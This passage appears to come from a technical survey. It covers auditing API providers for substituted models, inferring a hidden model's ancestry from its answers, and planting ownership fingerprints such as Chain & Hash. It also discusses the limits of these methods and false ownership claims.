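The auditor can't choose ε but can raise q with a better question. When Zhang and colleagues asked the same two Qwen3 models for a single number from a range of 100, q was only 6%, so close to the rate for honest answers that the question wasn't useful. The model also affects q. In a second set of runs, which ignored the length of the answers, q for 4-bit copies rose from 35% at 0.6 billion parameters to 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion.

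One hit proves substitution only if the original almost never produces one. In the 42% example, the threshold counted about 5% of honest answers as hits. At that rate, an honest provider would produce at least one hit in 72 queries about 97.5% of the time. To keep the false-positive rate across 72 queries at 5%, at most about one honest answer in 1,440 (0.05/72) can be a hit. Confirming that rate would take about 4,300 answers from the original without a hit.

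The alternative is to count hits and compare the total with what honest service would produce. If the original gives a hit on 5% of queries, 72 queries to it produce 3.6 hits on average, while 72 queries to a provider that diverts 10% of them produce about 6.3. The ranges of likely totals overlap heavily. Telling the two services apart with 5% error on each side takes roughly 500 queries, or roughly 1,750 if the provider diverts only 5%. Halving the diverted share therefore multiplies the number of queries needed by nearly four instead of two.

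Zhang and colleagues used this counting method in their large trial, with 80 queries per audit. They mixed real answers from 17 commercial models to imitate a dishonest gateway. The audit caught 10% diversion only 30% of the time. The detection rate rose to 67% at 20% diversion, 85% at 30% and 96% at 50%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, whose random strings were too alike or too ordinary for the method. False alarms averaged 1.7%, but for one pair the rate was 56%. A stricter calculation lowered the worst rate to 39%, but also made the audit less likely to detect diversion.

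The auditor can also use the share of hits to estimate how much traffic the provider diverted. If 20% of answers are hits, compared with 5% for the original and 55% for the substitute, the diverted share is (20 − 5)/(55 − 5), or 30%. In the trial, such estimates were typically within about four percentage points of the true share, provided the auditor already had samples from the substitute.

All of this assumes that the provider decides separately for each request whether to divert it. If it diverts traffic in long runs, 80 consecutive queries may fall within only a few runs. In a simulation with 30% diversion, statistical power fell from 100% to 77% when runs averaged 16 requests. Spreading an audit over several sessions would help.

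Requests for random bits are also easy to recognise. A simple text filter caught all 13 plain requests that Zhang and colleagues tried and three of four disguised ones. They suggest asking for a few random digits at the start of the answer to an ordinary question, so that a provider can't separate the audit from the customer's real work.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

An equality test flags a difference in answers whatever its cause, and some causes are trivial. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one provider's version of Mistral-7B every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time. Moving the same model to a different type of graphics chip also made the test flag it between 8% and 14% of the time, rather than the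 5% it should have.

The reference copy can also be at fault if its chat template produces a different prompt from the one the service uses. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date into every prompt. Gao and colleagues inferred from the token counts providers reported that the endpoints were using the older Llama 3 template, which did not insert the date, and they changed their reference to match.

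Legitimate providers often differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that offered the same open models through the gateway OpenRouter and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, including two that advertised the same 8-bit precision. They rightly treat these as real differences in service, but the differences don't necessarily mean that anyone had swapped a model.

IRIS flagged small changes in temperature only 8% of the time. When the model was the same but did a different amount of reasoning before answering, IRIS flagged 61% of audits, not far below the 78% for a different model. Zhang and colleagues reply that a customer would see the change in the number of tokens on the bill. That helps customers who check their bills, but the test can still wrongly suggest that the model was replaced.

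In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, measured this problem directly. A relay is a third party that resells access to other companies' models. Their audit uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and sends each one 50 times. The software compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the original, using a standard chi-squared test, and then combines the five p-values:

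T = average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent heavily weights very small p-values. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the others give 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined value is about 0.005, so one revealing prompt is enough to detect a difference.

With the settings under control, Miao and colleagues tested the audit on all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct, counting both substituted and honest services. An audit of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus a one-time cost of 6 to 96 cents for the stored answers.

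They then kept the model the same and varied its configuration in up to 26 ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, but the other three models often failed under some of these changes. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol passed none after larger changes, such as a persona or a long block of irrelevant text. Miao and colleagues therefore take a failure to mean only that the relay's answers are inconsistent with the original's under the requested settings. Their test alone can't identify the cause, which could be another model, a hidden prompt or an added search tool.

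In some services, such as coding agents (programs that use a model to read, edit and run code), the provider commonly chooses the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons first. Changing these then doesn't breach the settings the user requested. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited honest services that ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations, taken from the model card and common practice. With reasoning switched off, the MMD test, the rank test and IRIS rejected the honest service in every audit. The other methods tested, including LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to crafted prompts, also wrongly flagged honest services in at least one configuration.

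When Lu and colleagues tested their own evidence on the open models against the default configuration alone, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-positive rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. A larger sample is better at detecting any real difference, including innocent ones such as those in this test.

Allowing a margin of tolerance didn't solve the problem either. On a standardised measure of how the agent behaved, three honest configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered copies of the model were 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A test with a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest provider detected none of these copies.

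CertClaim, published in November 2026, changes the null hypothesis. The auditor lists every configuration that the provider is allowed to use, collects answers from the original in each one, and calculates a separate p-value for each. The service fails only if the largest p-value is below the significance level. At the 5% level, a service with p-values of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.40 for three permitted configurations would pass, because its answers are consistent with the third. If the third p-value were 0.02, the service would fail.

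Each p-value combines several kinds of evidence, including how the agent works through coding tasks and how it answers separate probe questions. A 4-bit copy might work like the original with one system prompt and answer probes like the original with another. CertClaim combines the evidence for each configuration before comparing configurations, so a single configuration has to explain all of it. This caught all such 4-bit copies of Qwen3.5-27B, while a version that chose the best configuration separately for each kind of evidence caught two-thirds.

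Comparing the same Qwen3.5-27B evidence with all nine configurations instead of the default cut false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. Lu and colleagues report acceptable false-positive rates in all 18 combinations of model, agent program and task set. They counted a rate as acceptable if the measurements were statistically compatible with a true rate of 5% or less, so one combination with a measured rate of 7.1% qualified. They also report an average AUC of 0.992, while no earlier method averaged above 0.77.

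Detection was weakest for merged models, with an AUC of 0.877. CertClaim missed most merges of the coding model Devstral with a small share of its predecessor, because these merges changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted settings did. When a provider diverted a quarter of its traffic, one batch of tasks was enough to detect this in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the model. If the provider could recognise the probes and answered half of them with the genuine model, detection of the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%.

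CertClaim protects honest providers from false accusations only if they use a configuration on its list. Adding configurations protects more providers but gives a substitute more ways to pass the test. Someone also has to decide which versions count as the model the customer paid for. Lu and colleagues put Alibaba's own 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B on the list but treated Alibaba's 4-bit version as a substitute.

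## Tracing a hidden model's ancestry from its answers

An equality test can show that a service's answers differ from the original model's, but fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers. A developer who suspects that a rival's chatbot runs on an altered copy of their model needs a looser comparison that can identify which known model the hidden one is or comes from, often just by asking it questions.

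### Asking the model its name

The simplest question is "What model are you?" A language model can't inspect its own weights, so its answer comes from its training or from the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's question. An operator can make a model give any name by writing it there.

Models also give wrong names without any such instruction. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this in 7 of 27 models (26%), and cites reports that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when answering in Chinese. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (27%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

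*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) attributes most wrong names to training on other models' outputs, typically OpenAI's. Li and colleagues attribute them to hallucination, because the confused models' answers were otherwise quite unlike those of the models they named. The two explanations are compatible. A model can learn the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from text that ChatGPT wrote, even if the model contains none of ChatGPT's weights. A wrong name is therefore a hint about the training data and very weak evidence of descent. It can even suggest the wrong parent. Pasquini and colleagues examined a medical fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B that said OpenAI had developed it, while the unmodified model correctly named Meta.

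Newer models do better when the question is direct. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact version. Indirect questions still produce many wrong names. In *STEMMA* (2026), Krishna and Jain hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures and tested 16 models. The models plainly gave a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. That share fell from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the later versions to state their identity correctly. If so, a correct name is evidence of that training but little evidence of what else went into the model.

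The name a model gives itself is more useful when other evidence agrees with it. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that called itself Gemma 4, a Google model. Its other answers also fitted Gemma 4 best, and the number of tokens billed for each message matched the count from Gemma 4's tokenizer.

### Matching answers to known models

Pasquini and colleagues also use wrong names, since a model that always gives the same wrong name is easy to recognise. For their tool, LLMmap, they looked for questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers consistently, whatever its system prompt. Their pool of about 50 included questions about the model itself, harmful requests (which models refuse in characteristic wording), ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?" and sentences that mix languages. They chose eight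 from this pool that worked well together.

LLMmap then identifies a model in four steps:

1. It sends the eight queries and collects the answers.
2. A ready-made program converts each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs into a single signature of 384 numbers.
4. The software compares this signature with those of known models and returns the one with the highest cosine similarity.

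Pasquini and colleagues ran each of 42 models with 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and added documents. They trained the network in the third step to give similar signatures to the same model under different settings and dissimilar signatures to different models.

LLMmap picked the right one of the 42 models 91% of the time on settings it had not seen. A version that chooses directly from a fixed list of 42 names reached 95.3%, but it has to be retrained to add a model. With the signature-based version, a user can add a model by querying it and storing the resulting signature. This version was 81% accurate on models the network had never trained on.

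Parikh's method needs no neural network. It asks everyday questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", and counts how often each known model gives each answer. The estimated probability that a model gives a particular answer is

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

where n is how many times the model gave that answer before, N is how many times Parikh asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose V is 20 and model A said "petrichor" in six of eight earlier samples, while model B never did. The formula gives 6.1/10 = 0.61 for A and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for B. A single "petrichor" from the hidden model therefore favours A by 61 to 1. The software multiplies the probabilities for all the answers and picks the model with the highest product.

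Forty answers were enough to identify the exact model among 94 candidates in 92.5% of trials, and the right family in 96%. In a test of 14 models with 31 questions, each asked twice, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% when a hidden system prompt gave the model a made-up persona.

### When the true model is not in the set

A nearest-match search always returns a match, even if the true model is missing from the reference set. A fixed cut-off on the smallest distance proved unreliable for catching such cases because typical distances varied from model to model. Pasquini and colleagues instead added a classifier that uses the distribution of the hidden model's distances to all the stored signatures, including their minimum, average and spread. They tested it on ten new models, once with each model's signature in the reference set and once without. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for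 guessing, so it would still quite often name a known model when the real one was missing, or reject a model that was in the set.

The nearest match may also be a relative. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tune of it. Such a mismatch is an error when identifying a version, but it is still evidence of ancestry. The strength of that evidence depends on the fine-tuning. Of five fine-tunes of Llama 3.1-8B, the one altered only to stop it refusing requests had the signature closest to the original's. The medical fine-tune, which also gave the wrong developer, had the signature furthest from it.

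Parikh's results include Palmyra X5, a model sold by the company Writer, which hasn't named a base model for it. Out of the 94 models, its nearest neighbour was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B by a wide margin, and Qwen3 235B's nearest neighbour was Palmyra X5. Parikh concludes only that the two answer alike. One could descend from the other, or both could have learned from similar text. A hidden prompt may also be shaping Palmyra's answers, since Writer's service billed 243 input tokens for a one-line question that used 12 on GPT-4o.

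### Testing for descent

To judge whether two models are suspiciously alike, an investigator needs to know how alike unrelated models are. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that measures both. The software sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and a set of models known to be unrelated, then counts how often the suspect's output tokens match those of each other model. If the suspect matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches the unrelated models, the test classifies it as a descendant of that parent.

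For example, suppose the suspect agrees with the suspected parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with an unrelated model on 500. If the suspect's true rates of agreement with both were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in a million. Because the test makes many such comparisons, each one needs stronger evidence. With ten comparisons and a 5% limit on the overall chance of a false positive, the simplest correction requires a p-value below 0.5% for each.

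Nikolic and colleagues tried the test on two collections totalling more than 600 models. Of the models it reported as derivatives, 90–95% were derivatives (precision), and it found 80–90% of all the real derivatives (recall). These are good results for a method that uses only a model's answers, but the models tested had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones.

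A test that works on the models used to develop it may fail on others. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that inferred a model's family from the number of tokens a service reported for each prompt. The test made no errors during development. On a fresh set of cases, with its thresholds fixed, it gave a usable result for only half, and among those it found only half of the related pairs. Token counts depend on the tokenizer and the chat template, which separately trained models can share.

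### Newer fingerprints

Several newer methods measure how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why these changes might reveal more than the answers themselves. A simple unit in a neural network computes Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W the weight, K a constant and f a function that compresses its input. Y gives only a compressed view of W, but the rate at which Y changes with X is W × f′(WX + K), which includes W as a direct factor. The paper proves that this rate carries more information about W than Y does, though only for a single unit and with a simplifying approximation.

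An outsider can't compute the rate of change of a hidden model, so their method, ZeroPrint, estimates it from queries. It asks the model to complete a piece of code, then repeats the request with a few words replaced by near-synonyms. It converts the prompts and answers into lists of numbers and finds the grid J that best fits

change in answer ≈ J × change in prompt

The grid J is a model's fingerprint, and two models count as related if their grids are similar enough. The software sends each of ten prompts 20 times to average out randomness.

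Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare the changes in two models' answers directly, without estimating J. They swap neighbouring letters in a few words of each prompt and record the direction in which each model's answer changes. They then subtract each model's average change, which removes what all its changes have in common, and check whether the two models' remaining changes match for the same swaps. When they shuffled one model's changes so that the swaps no longer lined up, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

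Both methods have been tested on LeaFBench, a benchmark with 149 model versions that include fine-tuned, merged and distilled models and models with added system prompts. The table, from Han and colleagues, compares them with LLMmap, the MMD equality test, LLM DNA (another method that relies on a trained classifier) and REEF, which uses a model's internal activity.

| Method | What it needs | AUC | Derivatives found at 1% false positives |
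|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Weights | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| LLM DNA | Answers | 0.806 | 29.2% |
| SetPrint | Answers | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | Answers | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| MMD equality test | Answers | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |

In the last column, which matters most for accusations, even the best method that uses only answers misses about six in ten derivatives. LLMmap's low score is consistent with its 95% accuracy at naming models, because telling 42 known versions apart is a different task from recognising an altered copy of one.

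*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) reports much better results, but its method needs more access. The method relies on the observation that a model's wording varies from run to run while the probabilities behind it stay fairly stable. The researchers can't see the hidden model's probabilities, so they collect its answers and calculate how probable each token is under the suspected parent and under three unrelated models. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a signature. The score is high only if this signature is close to the suspected parent's, and closer to it than to the unrelated models' signatures.

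With a 3% false-positive rate, this method found 87–100% of the derivatives of five source models, but only 54% for Llama 3.1-8B. ZeroPrint found 39–52% in the same tests. These tests didn't use LeaFBench, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Scores were lower for fine-tuned and merged models than for quantized ones. The method also requires the suspected parent's weights, so if that parent is closed, only its developer can use it. Yang and colleagues advise treating the results as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

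Factual mistakes can also serve as a fingerprint. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change each time. For some facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models are less likely to give. On questions about these facts, four reference models repeated their own earlier answers 84–93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44–79% of the time.

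Fang and colleagues' audit counts how often a service's answers differ from the reference's recorded answers and raises an alarm if there are more differences than the reference's own inconsistency can explain. It caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 46 trials with the genuine model, 30 of them with changed prompts and settings, but that result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 6%. The audit is an equality test, though a more tolerant one than most. Fang and colleagues don't offer it as a test of descent, and it is unclear how many of a model's characteristic mistakes survive fine-tuning.

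### Models trained on similar data

All the tests of descent assume that a derivative behaves more like its parent than an unrelated model does. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a case where this is false. Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped are open models from the research group EleutherAI. Their makers trained them separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for the second. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often other models agreed with Pythia-1.4b, following Nikolic and colleagues' method:

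| Model compared with Pythia-1.4b | Relationship | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune for conversation | Derivative | 0.821 |
| Pythia-1.4b-deduped | Trained separately on similar text | 0.798 |
| A fine-tune on technical documentation | Derivative | 0.771 |
| Ten models from other developers | Unrelated | 0.488–0.645 |

Any cut-off low enough to flag the second fine-tune as a descendant would also flag the separately trained model. The p-value makes this false match look more convincing. The ten unrelated models average 0.584 with a standard deviation of 0.048, so Pythia-1.4b-deduped is 4.4 standard deviations above them, which gives p ≈ 0.00001. This shows that the two models are more alike than models from different developers usually are, but it would be wrong to conclude that one descends from the other.

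Sending more prompts wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same misleading agreement more precisely. Including a model trained on similar data in the unrelated set would prevent this false match, but the higher baseline could then hide real fine-tunes. Investigators also often can't tell which models were trained on similar data, because most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data.

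The objection rests mainly on one pair of small models, tested with prompts from text that both had trained on, which may have raised their agreement. But Kuditipudi and colleagues cite a similar result from another team's test. Two versions of Mistral-7B, which they describe as independent, matched each other better than the first version matched any of its fine-tunes.

The newer fingerprinting methods only partly resolve this objection. SetPrint subtracts what a model's changes have in common with each other, but this doesn't remove patterns that two models learned from the same text. Yang and colleagues' method tests whether the suspect is closer to the suspected parent than to three unrelated models, and a model trained separately on similar data might well pass. LeaFBench scores are averaged over all unrelated pairs, so they don't show how often each method fails on the hardest pairs.

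Matching answers alone can't show whether two models share ancestry or only training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test can distinguish the two by looking for traces of the order in which the original saw its training text, but it requires a record of that order. Comparing weights also works, as it did for the two OLMo models trained on the same dataset.

### Searching two million models

Even a test that handled similar data well would produce mostly false matches in a large search. Suppose a hosting site has two million models, 1,000 of them derived from a developer's original. The developer checks them all with a test that performs as SetPrint does on LeaFBench, where it finds 40.3% of derivatives at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test would correctly flag about 403 models and wrongly flag about 19,990.

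| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 1,000 | 403 |
| Unrelated | 1,999,000 | 19,990 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 20,393 |

Searching 2 million models at 200 queries each would take 400 million queries and produce about 20,000 false matches. Only 2% of the flagged models would be real derivatives.

The same test is far more informative when applied to a single model already under suspicion. If other evidence, such as a former employee's account, puts the probability of descent at 50%, a match raises it to about 98% (0.403 / (0.403 + 0.01)). If the prior probability is 10%, a match raises it to 82%. Nikolic and colleagues' precision of 90–95% likewise depends on the share of derivatives in their collections, and would be much lower in a search where derivatives are rare.

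The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 5,000 for even half the flagged models in the large search to be real derivatives. LeaFBench is too small to confirm such a rate, since its 13 source models and 149 versions form fewer than 2,000 pairs. The developer can download flagged models from a hosting site and compare their weights, which is a much stronger test, but can't do this with a model hidden behind an endpoint.

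## Identifying marks planted before release

Unrelated models can answer alike because their training data is similar. To make its model easier to distinguish, a developer can train it before release to give arbitrary answers to a few secret prompts. An unrelated model is unlikely to give those answers, so a hidden model that does probably contains the developer's weights. Researchers also call these planted marks "fingerprints" or "watermarks", but unlike fingerprints that need no planting, the developer has to add them before release.

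At least one company has marked the copies it gave to customers. After an anonymous user posted the Miqu-70B model online in 2024, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*).

### Planting a mark with Chain & Hash

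Chain & Hash is a marking method from three researchers at Microsoft. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, set five requirements for a mark:

- transparency: the model works as well as before, and outsiders can't easily spot the mark;
- efficiency: checking for it takes few queries;
- persistence: it survives changes in how someone runs the model, such as a new system prompt;
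- robustness: it survives changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning or quantization;
- unforgeability: nobody can fake a mark in order to claim another developer's model.

They assume that the copier knows the method and controls the weights, while the developer can only send queries.

The developer first chooses ten prompts, which can be strings of ten random tokens or natural questions that people rarely ask. Models memorise random strings better, but a host can filter out gibberish, so natural questions are safer for a specialised model whose users only write ordinary sentences.

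Next, the developer draws up a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt". A hash function decides which answer goes with each prompt:

Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ, Q, R), position in the list = Hᵢ mod 256

Here qᵢ is the prompt, Q is the full set of ten prompts and R is the list of answers. The remainder after dividing by 256 is the last byte of the digest. If that byte is 75, the secret answer is the one at position 75. Changing any prompt changes all ten digests, which is why the set is called a chain. Without the hash, a false claimant could ask someone else's model ten odd questions, write down the replies and present them as a secret mark.

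The developer then fine-tunes the model on the prompts and their assigned answers. Some training examples put a system prompt before the secret prompt, and others surround it with a few random tokens, so that the model learns to give the secret answer in any setting. Further examples pair ordinary questions with the original model's answers. Training minimises

L = L_mark + λ × L_KL

The first term is small when the model gives the secret answers, and the second is small when the model's token probabilities on ordinary questions stay close to the original's. λ, set to 1, balances the two. Training stops once every secret answer has a probability of at least 90%.

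To verify the mark, the developer reveals the prompts, the list and the hash function, so anyone can recompute the answers. A prompt counts as a match if the suspect model's reply begins with the right answer, and two matches out of ten prompts establish the claim.

Russinovich and colleagues marked four models, raising the average probability of a secret answer from below 0.1% to between 94% and 100%. Scores on six standard benchmarks changed by at most about 3% for the three instruction-tuned models, but the fourth, a base model, lost 6% on a mathematics test when the secret prompts were natural questions.

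### How likely a chance match is

If each prompt has one right answer in 256, the chance of guessing all ten is (1/256)¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. The rule requires only two matches, though, and the chance of getting at least two is much higher:

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067

That is about one in 1,500, but it assumes a model that always picks its reply from the list, whereas real models can give any reply. Russinovich and colleagues instead assume one match per 1,000 prompts, which is more than any of their unmarked models produced. This gives a false-positive rate of 4.48 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 22,000. A marked model that gives each secret answer 90% of the time passes more than 99.99% of tests.

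In a search of 2.9 million unrelated models, the test would still produce about 130 false matches. Requiring three matches instead of two would cut the expected number to about 0.3, but the test would then miss some copies in which further training has weakened the mark.

### Marks spread over ordinary answers

A host who discovers the ten prompts can block them. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead spread a faint mark over everything the model writes on one subject or in one language, such as French. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding text determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. They train the model to favour green tokens when it writes French and to behave as before otherwise. The answers look like normal French to a reader.

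The developer asks the suspect many French questions, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. If γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, g the share of green tokens in the answers and n the number of tokens, the test statistic (leaving out a small correction) is

Z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

Suppose 25% of the vocabulary is green, but 27% of the suspect's tokens are green. With 1,000 tokens, Z is 1.5, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, Z is 4.6, which would occur by chance about two times in a million. Asking more questions can therefore reveal a preference that later training has almost erased. Gloaguen and colleagues ask 1,000 questions with answers of up to 200 tokens, which costs about 20 cents.

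*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROSE, a method that trains a model to end its answers to mathematics problems with one of four secret sentence structures. One structure gives conclusions such as "The result comes to 42 after the values are added." To test a suspect model, the developer gives it 100 new problems and claims it if at least 22 conclusions fit. Marked models produced between 96 and 100 fitting conclusions, and three unmarked models produced none. But the threshold is based on three models, so the developer might wrongly claim another model that happens to phrase its conclusions this way.

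### A separate mark for each customer

A developer who gives every customer a differently marked copy can find out which copy leaked. But training each mark separately takes time. Chain & Hash needed between eight minutes and ten hours per model on eight data-centre graphics chips.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to generate the marks. The developer describes a secret prompt and its answer in words, and the network turns the description into a low-rank weight change, like a LoRA adapter, in one step. Adding this change to the model's weights plants the mark. Training the network takes 25 to 120 hours on one graphics card, but each new mark then takes almost no computation.

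On 300 descriptions that the network had not seen, between 96% and 100% of marks succeeded, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 answers with the secret prompt and 100 without it, and counted a mark as successful if the two sets differed significantly in their similarity to the target answer. This is a low bar because it shows only that the prompt has an effect. To accuse a particular customer, a developer would need to know how often the model gives the right answer, which this test doesn't measure.

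Customers might also compare their copies to find the marks. Russinovich and colleagues propose giving every pair of copies at least two secret prompts in common, so that some marks look the same in both. For N copies, that takes N(N − 1) prompts. Ten copies would need 90 prompts, and a hundred would need 9,900, with 198 in each copy.

### Which changes a mark survives

A system prompt can easily hide a mark if the developer hasn't trained the model with varied system prompts. In Russinovich and colleagues' tests, an instruction to talk like a pirate hid marks planted without this training. With it, marks that used random tokens kept a strength above 99% under all seven instructions, and marks that used natural questions averaged 83%. Converting the models to 8-bit precision lowered the strength by less than 2.5 percentage points.

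Fine-tuning did more damage. Russinovich and colleagues measured how many times a developer would have to go through the prompts for a 99% chance of two matches. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model fine-tuned on medical conversations, the developer would need between one and 25 passes, depending on the type of prompt and the system prompt. With a base model that had natural-question marks, it would take up to 270 passes after general instruction training.

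They count these marks as surviving, but repeated passes also give an unmarked model more chances to match. At one accidental match per 1,000 queries, an unmarked model would pass the two-match test about 2% of the time after 25 passes and about 72% of the time after 270. The false-positive rate of one in 22,000 applies only to a single pass. A developer who needs hundreds of passes would have to require more matches or compare the suspect with unmarked models.

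Sun and colleagues retested several methods on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using the smallest Qwen model for fine-tuning and distillation. The table gives the number of tests in which the developer could still detect the mark. Pruning here means setting half the weights to zero. CTCC is an earlier method that ties its secret answer to a relation between several turns of a conversation.

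| Mark | Changed system prompt | 4-bit copy | Half the weights pruned | Fine-tuned | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Spread-out watermark | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| CTCC | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| PROSE | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The result for the spread-out watermark contradicts that of Gloaguen and colleagues, who detected it on all three of their models after every change they tried, including eight kinds of fine-tuning. They planted the watermark in French, while Sun and colleagues planted it in mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words and so leaves a fainter signal. On one of Sun and colleagues' models, the watermark barely passed the test before anyone changed the model. Sun and colleagues also had to reconstruct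 parts of Chain & Hash that its makers hadn't released. Their table is therefore weak evidence that PROSE is the best method, but it does show that a mark's survival depends heavily on how well the developer planted it.

Prompt2Fingerprint's success rates were 94% to 100% after 8-bit conversion. After fine-tuning, each of the 15 models tested kept at least nine of its ten marks, again by the lenient measure.

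### What a missing mark means

These experiments mostly changed the models without trying to remove the marks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a determined host could defeat all ten schemes they tested while keeping the model useful.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model is unrelated to the original. Suppose an investigator thinks a suspect model is equally likely to be a fine-tuned copy or an unrelated model, and that the mark survives fine-tuning half the time, as Chain & Hash did in Sun and colleagues' four tests. Finding no mark lowers the probability of a copy only from 50% to 33%. If the host is skilled and had reason to remove the mark, the probability stays close to 50%.

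The same result is strong evidence that an endpoint is not serving the unaltered original. A model that gives each secret answer 90% of the time would produce fewer than two matches in ten about once in 100 million tests. If the mark is missing, the provider has almost certainly changed the weights, interfered with the prompts or answers, or served something else.

### False claims of ownership

Xiong, Wu and colleagues object in *iSeal* to fingerprints that need no planting. Anyone who can query a model can find some unusual behaviour in it and call that behaviour their mark, so several people could each claim to own the same model.

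Chain & Hash makes false claims harder but doesn't rule them out. A false claimant could collect a model's replies to ten prompts, put them in the list of 256 answers and reorder the list until the hash matched two of the replies to their prompts. Each order has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of working, so a computer would find one almost immediately. Matching all ten would take about 10²⁴ attempts, which is infeasible. The two-match rule is therefore safe only if the claimant fixed the prompts and the list before having access to the suspect model.

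A dated commitment can prove that a mark was planted before release. The developer computes a digest of the model, the secret prompts and their answers, and posts it to a public log before releasing the model. The digest keeps the secrets hidden but makes any later change to them detectable. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes what a judge should check in a dispute. The claimant's model and the suspect model must both show the mark, the revealed secrets must match the digest, and the claimant's commitment must predate any made by the suspect model's developer.

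Registration dates don't stop a claimant who prepares false evidence in advance. Image classifiers often make the same mistakes on specially altered pictures, even when different companies trained them. Liu and colleagues showed that a claimant can register such pictures today and use them against a model that doesn't exist yet. The attack worked against every scheme they tested and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found that a dishonest developer who registered first could claim independent models registered later. A judge could guard against this by trying the claimant's prompts on several models known to be unrelated. If those models also give the "secret" answers, the answers aren't evidence of copying.

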